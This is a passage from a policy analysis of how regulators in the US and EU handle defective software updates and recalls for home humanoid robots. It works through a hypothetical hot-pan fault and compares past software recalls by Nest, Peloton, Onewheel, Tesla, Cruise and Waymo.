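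Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose a scheme specifically for autonomous robots. It relies on continuous comparison with the robot's certified behaviour. If B is the range of certified behaviour and S(t) is the robot's observed state at time t, its distance from the certified range is

Δ(t) = inf ‖S(t) − b‖, taken over all b in B.

The distance is zero while the robot stays within the certified range and grows the further it goes outside that range. In practice, nobody can measure the distance as a single number, so the certificate would list substitute measurements for the model and for the robot's abilities, work and surroundings. If the surroundings change too much, as they might when a family has its first baby, the original certificate is no longer a good basis for comparison, even if the robot has not changed.

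Under the ARC-2 proposal, confirmed bad results automatically reduce what the robot may do, while good results only make it eligible for a human review that could expand its permissions. This difference makes sense because a robot may seem to improve only because its tasks got easier. After a model update or a serious failure, the robot can receive a new baseline, and any confirmed failure that led to recertification becomes a compulsory test. In the hot-pan example, the maker would have to recreate the full worktop and the low table before certifying the replacement model.

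The proposal has not been tested on robots or simulated data, and Eide and Holt say they have no data for setting the thresholds. They also leave open how the maker and the operator would divide the duties. Their company develops governance tools for autonomous systems, so it could benefit if regulators adopted the idea. The FDA's approach has a firmer legal and practical basis, though ARC-2 deals more directly with robots whose behaviour or surroundings change between updates.

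### The position in the United States

No US agency approves ordinary home robots before sale, so there is no approval that an update could invalidate. A maker can retrain the model and send it to every customer the next day without showing any agency the test results.

Children's products are a partial exception. Where a federal children's safety rule applies, the maker must have an approved laboratory test the product, and test it again after a material change that could affect its compliance. A software update could count as such a change if it affected something the rule covers. But a new movement model might completely change a toy robot's behaviour without affecting, for example, the lead in its paint. These testing requirements don't cover household robots designed mainly for adults.

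Congress could give the CPSC a power like the FDA's to approve change plans, but the agency would first need the authority to approve robots before sale and staff who could judge the plans. A smaller step would be to require each maker to keep a written change plan and the test results for every update, which the CPSC could inspect after an accident. Makers could also adopt such plans voluntarily. A company that released a model after it had failed the company's own hot-pan test would then have great difficulty claiming that it could not have foreseen a later burn.

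## How a recall is ordered and carried out

If an over-the-air update makes 10,000 robots more dangerous, the maker can usually undo it within hours and doesn't need a regulator's permission. But owners may never learn that their robots were dangerous, and the fix won't reach every robot. A recall gives owners a warning and a remedy, and lets a regulator check the fix.

### From the report to an agreed plan

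The process usually begins with the company's Section 15(b) report. Judge's *Falling off the Fast Track* describes two routes from there. On the standard route, CPSC staff study the report and make a preliminary determination of whether the product has a defect that creates a substantial product hazard. A determination that it does puts pressure on the company to agree to a recall but does not order one. Only the Commission can make the formal finding, after offering a hearing.

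Under Fast Track, the company proposes a recall itself. In return, according to the CPSC, staff make no preliminary determination, but the company must stop selling the product immediately. CPSC's *Fast Track Questions* adds that the company must be ready to carry out its plan within 20 working days. It must offer either a full refund or a fully tested repair or replacement, with technical documents to support it. Staff can remove a company from Fast Track if it fails to meet the requirements.

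The maker in the hot-pan example reports on Monday 8 March 2027, so it would have until Monday 5 April. That is plenty of time for a rollback but may not be enough to retrain and test a model.

According to CPSC's *How to Conduct a Recall*, Fast Track avoids an extensive technical assessment of the defect. This makes sense when the remedy is a refund for a cot with a weak rail, because the effect of a refund is clear. It is less certain that retraining a model will fix a defect, and a quick review could leave the maker as the only one who has examined the repair closely.

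Both routes normally lead to a corrective action plan, which the company signs and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) approves. Under the CPSC's regulation, the plan describes the hazard, its cause if known, the remedy, the public notice and the steps to prevent a recurrence. The company doesn't have to admit that the product is hazardous. The plan has "no legally binding effect", but the CPSC can seek broader action if the plan doesn't protect the public.

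A consent order contains the same elements and is binding, with civil and criminal penalties for violating it. It would suit a robot maker that promises months of further work on its model, or one that may run out of money before finishing the work.

### If the company refuses

The CPSC's quickest response is to publish its own warning telling people to stop using the product. Arnold & Porter report that in its 2026 operating plan, the agency promises to issue such warnings when companies fail to act. A warning could persuade parents to keep the robot out of the kitchen, but it doesn't get them a refund or change the robot's software.

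To compel a remedy, the CPSC can file an administrative complaint, which leads to a hearing and possibly an order. This can take years. The agency filed a complaint against Amazon in July 2021 and issued its final order in January 2025. If a robot maker left the bad update in place while it fought a complaint for that long, its robots would burn about 50 children. The CPSC can ask a court to stop distribution while a case continues, for up to 30 days at a time unless the court extends it, but that would not affect the 10,000 robots already in homes.

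The CPSC can get a binding remedy faster under section 12 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, which lets it go directly to federal court if a product presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe personal injury. The court can order a public notice, recall, repair, replacement or refund.

The maker would probably dispute the word "imminent", since any one robot misplaces a hot pan only about once every 14 years. The CPSC could reply that the whole fleet leaves two pans a day within reach and burns a child about every 25 days. The agency's argument seems better, because the court's task is to protect the public, not just the average owner.

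### Repair, replacement or refund

After a hearing, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can order a company to repair the defect, replace the product with an equivalent one without the defect, or refund the purchase price. Under the current U.S. Code, the CPSC can order whichever of these remedies it considers to be in the public interest. An older passage in the CPSC's regulation leaves the choice to the company, but a statute overrides a regulation. In a negotiated recall, the company proposes a remedy and the CPSC accepts or rejects it. The owner has no legal right to choose in either case.

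Once an owner has had the product for a year, an ordered refund can be reduced by a reasonable allowance for use. Someone who paid $20,000 for a robot two years ago might therefore get much less back. The refund rule is also hard to apply to someone who rents a robot for $499 a month, because that person paid no purchase price. A negotiated plan could suspend the fee and let the customer cancel.

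The Act's list of remedies doesn't mention software, but the Act doesn't limit how a company may carry out a repair. An over-the-air update that removes the defect is a repair in the ordinary sense of the word, and the CPSC has accepted software updates in past recalls. It is harder to determine whether a particular update has removed the defect.

An update might also remove the hazard by removing a feature. When the Commission reviews whether an approved plan is effective or appropriate, it must consider whether the repair changes what the product was intended to do. If a maker sold its robot as a cook, permanently disabling cooking would be a poor repair unless the owner also got some money back. Disabling it for a few weeks while the maker tests a better model is much easier to defend.

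### Recalls in the European Union

The recall rules in the General Product Safety Regulation also cover consumer products that fall under machinery or radio equipment law. They would therefore apply to a humanoid home robot even where the regulation's requirement to keep a complaints register does not. The maker must act on its own initiative if a product is dangerous, and a national authority can order a recall if the maker fails to act.

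European owners have stronger rights than American ones. Article 37, reproduced in Eduverse's *Recalls, remedies and penalties*, requires an "effective, cost-free and timely remedy". The company must normally let the owner choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund, but it can offer only one if the others are impossible or disproportionately expensive. A refund must be at least the price paid.

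A maker with a working update could probably argue that refunding every robot would be disproportionate. But if retraining kept the company from completing the repair within a reasonable time, owners could claim a refund. Article 37 lists software updates among the things a company must supply when consumers carry out a repair themselves, so an update can count as a repair under EU law.

The company must directly contact every affected customer it can identify, using any customer data it holds, and publicise the recall more widely if it can't reach them all. Direct contact should be easy for a robot maker whose customers have accounts. The CPSC can order a company to write to known buyers, but only after a hearing or a court filing. In a voluntary recall, the CPSC has to negotiate this notice with the company.

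European recall notices follow a template set by the European Commission. They must tell people to stop using the product immediately. They may not play down the danger with phrases such as "voluntary" or "in rare situations", or by saying that nobody has reported an accident. The robot maker's notice could not reassure parents that the pan mistake is rare, even though it occurs only once in 100,000 tasks. In the United States, by contrast, a notice under a CPSC order must normally give the number of injuries and the ages of the injured.

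The required contents of an American recall notice include the model number, a photograph and the dates of sale, but not the software version. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can require other information, and it should require the software version for robots, because two robots of the same model bought on the same day may differ only in whether they have installed the fix.

National authorities in the EU also tell each other about measures against seriously dangerous products through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system, which the public can search online. Spanish authorities should therefore learn of a recall that begins in Germany. But if the alert names only the hardware, a Spanish inspector might pull repaired robots from sale or overlook unrepaired ones.

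### The CPSC's condition in 2026

President Trump dismissed the CPSC's three Democratic commissioners in May 2025. A court reinstated them in June, but the Supreme Court allowed their removal in July while their case continued. Republican commissioner Douglas Dziak resigned in August, leaving Acting Chairman Peter Feldman as the only member, according to Morrison Foerster's *It Takes Three to Quorum* (2026).

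In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that let Congress protect members of independent agencies from dismissal. CPSC's *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman Regarding the Supreme Court's Decision* (2026) welcomed the ruling as making officials accountable to the president. On 22 September an appeals court relied on the ruling to uphold the CPSC dismissals, as Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026) reported.

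The CPSC normally needs three commissioners for a quorum. Before Dziak left, he and Feldman voted to let the acting chairman exercise the Commission's powers over enforcement, hearings and regulation. The main exception, according to Keller and Heckman's *And Then There Was One…CPSC Continues Operations with One Commissioner*, was certain subpoenas. Without a quorum, the agency could still negotiate recalls, publish warnings and seek penalties, but it generally couldn't compel a company to produce witnesses or documents. The power to compel evidence would matter in a dispute with a robot maker, because the best evidence would be the company's own logs and test results.

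The delegated powers were also open to challenge. Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions* noted, while Feldman was still the only commissioner, that no court had ruled on whether the delegation was legal. A company facing a recall order then would have had an extra argument for resisting it.

The CPSC regained its quorum on 8 September 2026, when Brien Lorenze joined Feldman and Karen Sessions, who had taken office in August (CPSC, *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze*, 2026). Feldman now needs the new commissioners' agreement to use the delegated powers. On 10 September, the CPSC (2026) announced that Paul Brubaker had become executive director, Lorenze's former post.

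The quorum may not last. Feldman's term was due to end in October, but the law lets him stay for up to another year, and the CPSC (2026) still described him as acting chairman on 28 October. If he left and nobody replaced him, the other two could form a quorum for only six months.

Congress gave the CPSC $150.975 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Final FY26 Financial Services and General Government Minibus Summary*. For 2027, the administration asked for $135 million and 459 employees, and proposed moving the CPSC's functions into the Department of Health and Human Services. The move would require Congress to change the law. The National Consumers League (2026) opposed both the cuts and the move in a letter to senators.

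The CPSC's staff has already shrunk, from 525 employees to 445 in one fiscal year, according to its Office of Inspector General's *Management and Performance Challenges for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Field and laboratory staff fell by about 8%, much less than support staff, but the agency could not fill several critical posts, including chief financial officer. The inspector general also praised the current leaders for tackling management problems that their predecessors had neglected. But some former employees told Consumer Reports, for *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*, that they fear the agency is weaker than ever.

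The CPSC should still be able to manage a cooperative recall of 10,000 robots easily. In the 2024 fiscal year, when it had more staff, it handled 333 recalls covering 41 million products. A contested case would be much harder, because the agency would have to judge whether a retrained model was safe while the maker's engineers insisted it was. The agency would probably need outside experts.

### A recall for the hot-pan update

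Once the maker has confirmed the problem on Friday 5 March, it has five main options.

| Remedy | Speed | Reach | Proof that the hazard is gone | Loss to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Hours | Robots that connect | Good evidence of a return to the old rate, which was not zero | The update's improvements |
| Disabling cooking | Hours or days | Robots that connect | Strong, if separate code also stops the robot moving hot pans | Cooking |
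| Corrected model | Weeks or months | Robots that connect | Depends on testing the right conditions | Little, if other skills still work |
| Remote shutdown | Minutes or hours | Robots that connect | Very strong | The whole robot |
| Physical return | Weeks or months | Owners who respond | Complete for each robot returned | The whole robot, until a replacement or refund arrives |

Rolling back to the old version is the obvious first step, because the maker already knows how that version behaves. But the old version also misplaced about 73 pans a year, which may itself be a defect, so rolling back may remove the added risk without completing the recall. The maker also has to make sure rolling back doesn't reintroduce security flaws it has since fixed.

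Disabling cooking would remove most of the remaining risk, but it is harder than deleting an app because a vision-language-action model may have no separate cooking component. Even if the robot refuses requests to cook, its owner can still ask it to clear the hob, which may involve moving a hot pan. The maker would need a separate check that blocks the robot from handling any pan that has recently been on the heat. Engineers can test this rule much more thoroughly than they can test the model.

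Remote shutdown gives the strongest proof but is excessive for a fault limited to hot cookware. Before shutting down, the robot should put down whatever it is holding, turn off the hob if it was cooking, and sit or dock, because a humanoid that loses power may fall. Physical return makes even less sense here, since the hardware works and the maker would have to collect 10,000 heavy machines to change a file. Return becomes necessary if the maker can't produce a safe model and has to refund its customers.

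The maker's best plan is probably to roll back the update on Friday, block the robots from handling hot pans over the weekend, and restore cooking once a corrected model passes its tests. If the maker left the bad update running for eight weeks while it retrained the model, the robots would leave about 112 more pans within children's reach, and about two more children would be burned.

The maker shouldn't wait for the CPSC to approve the rollback, but it should tell owners what it has done. Otherwise, parents won't know that their robot may still be dangerous if it hasn't connected since Monday.

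### Testing the corrected model

Ordinary use would be a slow way to prove that the corrected model is better than the old one. The full fleet would have to run for 150 days without misplacing a pan to rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above one in 10 million tasks. During that time, the unproven model would be operating in family kitchens.

The maker can do much better if it knows when the mistake happens. Suppose the robot misplaces pans only when the worktop is full and a low table is nearby, and this combination occurs in one task in 5,000. The bad update, which misplaces a pan in one task in 100,000 overall, then does so in one of every 20 such situations, compared with one in 200 for the old version.

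The maker can set up that situation deliberately. If the corrected model completed 600 trials without a mistake, the maker could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that it fails less often than the old version. After 6,000 trials without a mistake, the maker could rule out an overall failure rate above one in 10 million at the same confidence level. A hundred test robots doing 20 tasks a day would finish 6,000 trials in three days.

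This shortcut works only if the maker has found all the conditions that cause the failure. If the robot also misplaces pans when someone calls it from another room, 6,000 perfect trials beside a low table won't reveal that. The maker should vary the kitchens, look for logged events that don't fit its explanation, and still release the corrected model in stages. Even without its own robot laboratory, the CPSC could usefully check this work by asking for the recordings and choosing some of the test conditions.

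### Offline robots and owners who refuse

Suppose 500 robots installed the bad update and then went offline. If their models run on board, each will keep leaving a pan within reach about once every ten days. They are only 5% of the fleet but would cause about a third of misplaced pans after the rollback.

Unlike the maker of a cot, the robot's maker can tell from its server records which robots have confirmed the fix. It can telephone the owners of the other 500, offer to transfer the update from a phone or memory stick, and send a technician if that fails. The corrective action plan should set a date for each step and require the maker to report how many robots still run the bad version. A limit that lets the robot use the hob only if it has connected recently would also help, provided the maker built it in before the recall.

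Some owners will refuse the update, perhaps because the robot folds towels better with the newer model. The CPSC's recall powers apply to companies, so it can't order a family to accept a repair. But federal law prohibits anyone from selling a product under a recall that the CPSC has ordered or agreed to, which should discourage owners from passing on an unrepaired robot.

Whether the maker should force the update is a harder question. An owner who lives alone might reasonably accept the risk, but a visiting toddler can't consent to it. The maker could require only the block on hot pans and let the owner decline the rest of the update. It should also keep safety fixes separate from new features and price changes, because owners who lose something they like in one update will be more reluctant to accept the next.

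### Owners who depend on the robot

A woman with limited mobility may depend on her robot to bring her meals and medicine and pick up things she drops. Shutting it down could put her in more danger than the hot-pan fault does, particularly if no children visit. Even a European-style instruction to stop using the robot immediately could harm her if she followed it and had no other help.

Before any recall, the maker should find out which customers rely on their robots by asking them at setup and letting them update the answer. In this recall, her robot could keep doing every task that doesn't involve hot cookware. A teleoperator might take over cooking if she agreed to the camera access, or the maker could pay for meals until the corrected model was ready.

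If the robot had to be sent away for repair, she would need a replacement or a human carer before it left. Under a CPSC order, a company must reimburse reasonable and foreseeable expenses owners incur in obtaining the remedy. She could argue that paying a carer while the robot is away is such an expense, especially if the maker advertised the robot as help for older people. The law doesn't clearly settle this, so the recall plan should expressly promise to reimburse it.

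### When the maker has gone bankrupt

A recall by software update works only if someone can still send the update. Embodied, which made a children's robot called Moxie, warned owners in December 2024 that the company was closing and that the robot would stop working without its cloud service. A robot that stops working is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a humanoid that runs its movement model on board could keep cooking with a known fault for years after its maker closed.

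The CPSC can order an importer, distributor or retailer to provide a remedy if the maker can't. This helps people who bought their robot from a large shop, but someone who bought directly from an American maker's website may have no other company to seek a remedy from. US bankruptcy law generally lets regulators continue safety proceedings against a bankrupt company, but owners claiming refunds would usually have to wait with its other creditors. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require a maker that is closing down to warn authorities and users beforehand.

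A well-secured robot installs only updates that carry the maker's digital signature, so even if there is money for a repair, an engineer with a corrected model can't install it without the signing key. Selling the key with the company's other assets could be dangerous, because whoever held it could change the behaviour of every robot in the fleet.

The maker could prepare for its own failure by depositing its last safe model, the customer list and the means of signing an update with an independent custodian, together with enough money to run a recall. The custodian would release them only if the company failed, and only for safety repairs. The robot should also have a control that works without a server and lets the owner switch off risky tasks such as cooking. Neither measure would be much use if arranged after the money had run out, so a regulator that wanted protection against robots left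 without a maker would have to require both before the first sale. In the United States, the CPSC could at least ask for these safeguards in a consent order with a maker whose finances looked weak.

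## What past software recalls show

No regulator seems to have recalled a robot vacuum, robot mower or humanoid because of a decision its software made. That is weak evidence that these robots are safe, since a robot vacuum is too small to do much harm and very few homes have a humanoid. The closest precedents are recalls of a few household products and, above all, of cars that drive themselves or help the driver.

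| Recall | Products | What the new software did | Time from first known sign to remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nest Protect smoke alarm, 2014 | 440,000 | Switched off one feature | Seven weeks from the last sale to the recall | Worked on alarms that received it |
| Peloton Tread+ treadmill, 2021 | 125,000 | Locked the machine after use, alongside a refund | Over two years | Partial; a physical guard came later |
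| Onewheel electric skateboard, 2023 | 300,000 | Added a warning buzz | About four years from the first reported death | Unknown |
| Tesla Autopilot, 2023 | 2,031,220 | Added alerts and checks on the driver | Seven years from the first death | Regulator doubted it |
| Cruise driverless taxi, 2023 | 950 | Kept the car still after certain crashes | Five weeks | Little driverless use afterwards |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped the car from moving off too early | Eight weeks | Under investigation |
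| Waymo, flooded roads, 2026 | 3,791 | Kept cars away from risky roads | Same day | Temporary measure only at filing |
| Waymo, construction zones, 2026 | 3,871 | Improved recognition of closed lanes | Eleven weeks | Similar incidents followed |
| Waymo, closed lanes, 2026 | 4,488 | Nothing final yet | Still open | Cars are off freeways |

### Household products

The Nest Protect was a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that people could silence by waving an arm. IEEE Spectrum reported that Nest found in its laboratory that the software could mistake other movement for a wave, so activity near the alarm during a fire could delay the warning. Nobody had reported an injury. According to CPSC's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014), the repair was an update that disabled the wave feature. Connected alarms installed it automatically, but owners of unconnected ones first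 had to link them to the internet.

Switching off the wave feature almost certainly worked on every alarm that received the update, because the alarm could still detect smoke without the feature. It was also much quicker than correcting the feature. Nest expected to need two or three months to design and test a corrected version and get safety agencies in three countries to approve it.

The Onewheel is a self-balancing electric skateboard that can stop balancing and throw riders who push it past its limits. CPSC's *Future Motion Refuses to Recall Deadly Onewheel Skateboard* (2022) announced that the maker had refused the agency's request to stop sales and warn customers. At least four people had died. The agency and the company agreed on a recall ten months later.

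Under CPSC's *Future Motion Recalls Onewheel Self-Balancing Electric Skateboards Due to Crash Hazard* (2023), owners of four newer models had to use an app to install an update that makes the board buzz when it nears its limits. Owners of the two oldest models could get a partial refund in store credit after disposing of the board. The agency told all owners to stop riding immediately, although the update was up to a week away for one model and up to six weeks for the other three.

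The buzz only warns the rider, and the board can still throw someone who doesn't notice it or doesn't slow down in time. There seem to be no public figures on whether crashes have fallen since. For a robot, the equivalent would be an update that makes it announce "I am carrying something hot" before it puts the pan on the low table.

Peloton's Tread+ treadmill could pull children, pets and objects under its rear end. Peloton began receiving reports of this in December 2018 and had more than 150, including one of a child's death, when it told the CPSC in March 2021. It recalled the treadmill that May and offered a full refund. For people who kept the machine, Peloton added software that locked it after use until someone entered a passcode. The lock stops a child from starting the belt, but it doesn't protect a toddler who walks up behind a parent who is running. In 2023 the CPSC approved a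 rear guard that addresses this danger.

Connected products can also have ordinary mechanical faults. CPSC's *Amp Fit Recalls AMP Smart Fitness Machines* (2025) covers about 1,900 app-connected exercise machines with an arm that did not lock properly. A technician had to visit each home to replace a part.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control with automatic steering, and the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. The first death involving Autopilot was in 2016, when a Tesla drove under a lorry in Florida. AgriNews (2023) reports that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation of that crash without seeking a recall, then opened a new investigation in 2021 as more Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part.

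Tesla recalled just over two million cars in December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA that the agency mentions in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The software update made visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching the steering feature on and off, and added checks on whether the driver was paying attention. It could also suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, according to the recall report quoted by Teslarati. These changes were meant to address drivers' behaviour, not to improve the car's ability to detect obstacles such as a parked fire engine.

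In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query to investigate whether the remedy in Tesla's Autopilot recall was good enough. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and the agency's preliminary tests of updated cars. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that in one test, the agency covered the camera and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

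The camera test is better evidence than the crashes because it compared both versions of the software under the same conditions. Twenty crashes among two million cars could mean that the update failed or that it prevented many others, and nobody can tell which without knowing how far people drove with Autopilot on before and after the update. There seems to be no public record that the inquiry has closed, more than two and a half years after it opened.

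### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over as it normally would, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November with an update that kept them stationary after a crash like this. It estimated that the old software might cause a similar crash, with a risk of serious injury, once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's decision to conduct a recall at that rate is relevant to any maker that thinks its robot's mistakes are too rare to count as a defect, though Cruise acted only after someone had been badly hurt. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, so there was little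 chance to test the new software without a human at the wheel.

### Waymo

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the company's June 2026 recall as its sixth. The first three, in 2024 and 2025, followed collisions with a towed pickup truck, a utility pole, and gates and chains. The more recent ones mostly involve cars that misjudged a situation but didn't hit anything.

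**School buses.** Waymo's software has a feature that moves the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, a release dated 20 August 2025 improved how the software predicted what other road users would do, but made this older feature unsafe around school buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

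Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all its cars between 5 and 17 November. Its safety board did not decide to conduct a recall until 2 December, after considering factors such as how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. By then police had issued 12 citations, and NHTSA had opened an investigation because of media reports.

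Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its software update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. But Austin's school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after the company had announced software changes. Some of those cars may still have been running the old version, since the rollout lasted until November 17.

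That explanation became less plausible over time. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars, because most of the incidents it knew about had happened after the company said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone catches it, and schools are closed for much of the summer.

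**Flooded roads.** On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall in May. Like Nest, Waymo could restrict its product long before it could fix the fault.

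NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 occasions in April and May when Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones. Five happened in Phoenix on one day and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on another. Such clusters would be expected when every car runs the same software and encounters the same cones. The cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

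Waymo took its cars off the affected freeways and changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when it detects that the car may be in one. It also made its remote staff better able to help. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

Waymo recorded 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Nobody was hurt, but California's motor vehicle department called the cars an "imminent hazard" and banned them from the state's freeways (Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. It still has no final fix. At the same time, Waymo filed a second recall for cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer directed traffic by hand, a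 fault it had already corrected.

It is unclear from these numbers whether the June update had any effect, because the fleet had grown and the update may have dealt with some closures while missing others. Nobody outside the company can compare the rates without the number of freeway miles driven before and after the update. But the numbers do show that Waymo resumed service before it had found all the conditions in which its cars made the mistake. A robot maker could do the same if it tests its corrected model only beside a low table.

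### Who checked the fixes

Regulators mostly relied on the companies to check that their software fixes worked. The CPSC approved Nest's plan, according to *Nest recalling 440K smoke alarms for safety risk* (2014), and evaluated the Onewheel before warning the public about it, but neither recall notice mentions the agency testing the new software. NHTSA does not approve a carmaker's remedy before release. Waymo's report on the school-bus recall cites "successful validation" of its update but gives no results.

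NHTSA does question companies about their recalls. It sent Waymo a formal information request about school buses on 3 December 2025, the day after the company decided on the recall, and later told Waymo that its flood filing lacked a description of the final remedy. The Tesla inquiry is the clearest case in which the agency tested new software itself, and it did so after two million cars were due to receive the software. Covering a camera and timing the warnings is a fairly easy test, but to check whether a Waymo car still enters closed lanes, NHTSA would need to set up many different closures or use the company's simulator.

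Some software repairs have satisfied NHTSA. Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars in early 2025 because their power steering could fail, and fixed the problem with an update that dealt with voltage irregularities and stress on a circuit board. NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026, according to Quartz (2026). Engineers had traced that fault to a particular component. None of the repairs to Waymo's driving decisions since December 2025 has been resolved as clearly.

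### How many products get the fix

Over-the-air updates reach far more products than ordinary recalls do, but the published rates have different denominators.

| Recall | Share corrected | Out of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot, first quarter of 2024 | 89.7% | 2,031,220 recalled cars | Tesla's quarterly reports to NHTSA |
| Tesla Autopilot, end of 2025 | 98.8% | The same cars | The same reports |
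| Waymo, school buses | 100% | 3,067 cars, all owned by Waymo | Waymo's recall report |
| Ordinary consumer products | About 6% | Recalled products already with consumers | CPSC staff, at a 2017 workshop |
| Ordinary consumer products | About 65% | All recalled products, including unsold stock | The same |

The 6% figure slightly understates how well ordinary recalls work, because some people throw a recalled product away without telling anyone. Cheap products also lower the figure, and someone who paid $20,000 for a robot would be much more likely to respond than someone who paid $10 for a toy. The Tesla figures come from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), and the agency counts cars that did not need the repair as "remedied". Tesla also reported that none of its two million cars had been scrapped, stolen or exported in two years, which is hard to believe, so some of the 23,728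 cars without the update are probably no longer on the road.

If a correction reached only 89.7% of the 10,000 robots in the hot-pan example, the 1,030 uncorrected robots would leave about 75 pans a year within a child's reach. That is as many as the whole fleet left before the bad update.

A completion rate also measures only how many products received the remedy. Tesla's update reached nearly every car, and Waymo's school-bus update reached every Waymo car, yet NHTSA opened an inquiry into each remedy. Because nearly everyone gets a software repair, the doubt is about whether it works, whereas in an ordinary recall the regulator can usually assume that a new part works and worry about how few people will collect it.

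### Whether an update is a recall

Carmakers and some of their customers dislike calling an over-the-air software update a "recall". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the term "anachronistic and just flat wrong" in 2023. Digital Trends (2014) had already pointed out that owners of the recalled Nest alarms didn't have to send anything back, and Electrek (2024) put both "recall" and "fix" in quotation marks when writing about Autopilot.

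Critics of calling software updates "recalls" have a reasonable point about communication. Owners who hear that their robot is under recall may think they have to return it, and those who receive ten notices about updates already installed may ignore an eleventh that requires them to act. Recall counts also make a company that fixes many small faults by software look worse than one that leaves them unfixed.

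A recall has legal consequences even when nobody has to return the product. A carmaker that files one must describe the defect and explain when it learned of it. It normally has to notify owners and report how many cars it has fixed, and NHTSA can investigate whether the remedy was adequate. Almost everything known about Waymo's school-bus fault, including which software release caused it, comes from a recall Waymo filed after it had already updated the software in every car. If Waymo had treated the fix as a routine update, the public would have known about the fault only from a few videos and some traffic tickets.

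In practice, the disagreement is over which software updates require a recall. In September 2021, Tesla sent out an update that helped Autopilot detect emergency lights, and NHTSA asked the following month why Tesla hadn't filed a recall. The agency raised a similar question in its Autopilot inquiry about later updates that Tesla had left out of its Autopilot recall.

Tesla updated its Summon feature, which moves a car through a car park without anyone in it, without issuing a recall. NHTSA knew of about 100 crashes, none of which caused injuries, and closed its investigation of nearly 2.6 million cars in April 2026 (Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026)). Tesla had by then released six updates to improve the feature. Electrek reports that NHTSA said closing the case did not mean there was no defect. This seems a sensible result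 when the harm is scraped bumpers, but it would be a poor one if a home robot had burned children, because six quiet updates would leave parents unaware that anything had been wrong.

Clearer wording on recall notices would probably settle most of the argument. A notice could begin with "Safety recall: your robot has already installed the repair", so that owners know the fault was serious and that they don't need to send anything back. In the EU, the notice must have the heading "Product safety recall" anyway.

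### What does not carry over to homes

US states register cars, so a carmaker can find a car's current owner even after it has been resold. A robot maker knows who opened the account, but it may lose track of a robot if the owner sells it privately and the buyer never connects it. Recalls are easier still for Waymo, which owns its whole fleet and can stop every car without asking anyone. A company that rents out its robots is closer to Waymo's position.

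NHTSA has an office devoted to investigating vehicle defects, while the CPSC has to cover thousands of types of product. NHTSA also receives mandatory crash reports, one of which prompted its investigation into a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in January 2026. Companies write these reports themselves and can leave out important facts. Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty for omitting from its early reports on the San Francisco crash that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The CPSC doesn't have even this information for home robots, because nobody is required to send it a report every time one injures someone.

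Self-driving cars also make their mistakes in public. Police officers, school districts and journalists recorded Waymo cars passing school buses, and they supplied much of the evidence that the company's fix hadn't worked. When a home robot puts a hot pan on a low table, usually only the family could see it, and they may be in another room. The maker may therefore be the only one able to find out if its corrected model doesn't work.

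California could remove Waymo from its freeways within days because the company needs the state's permission to operate there, but a home robot needs no such permit.

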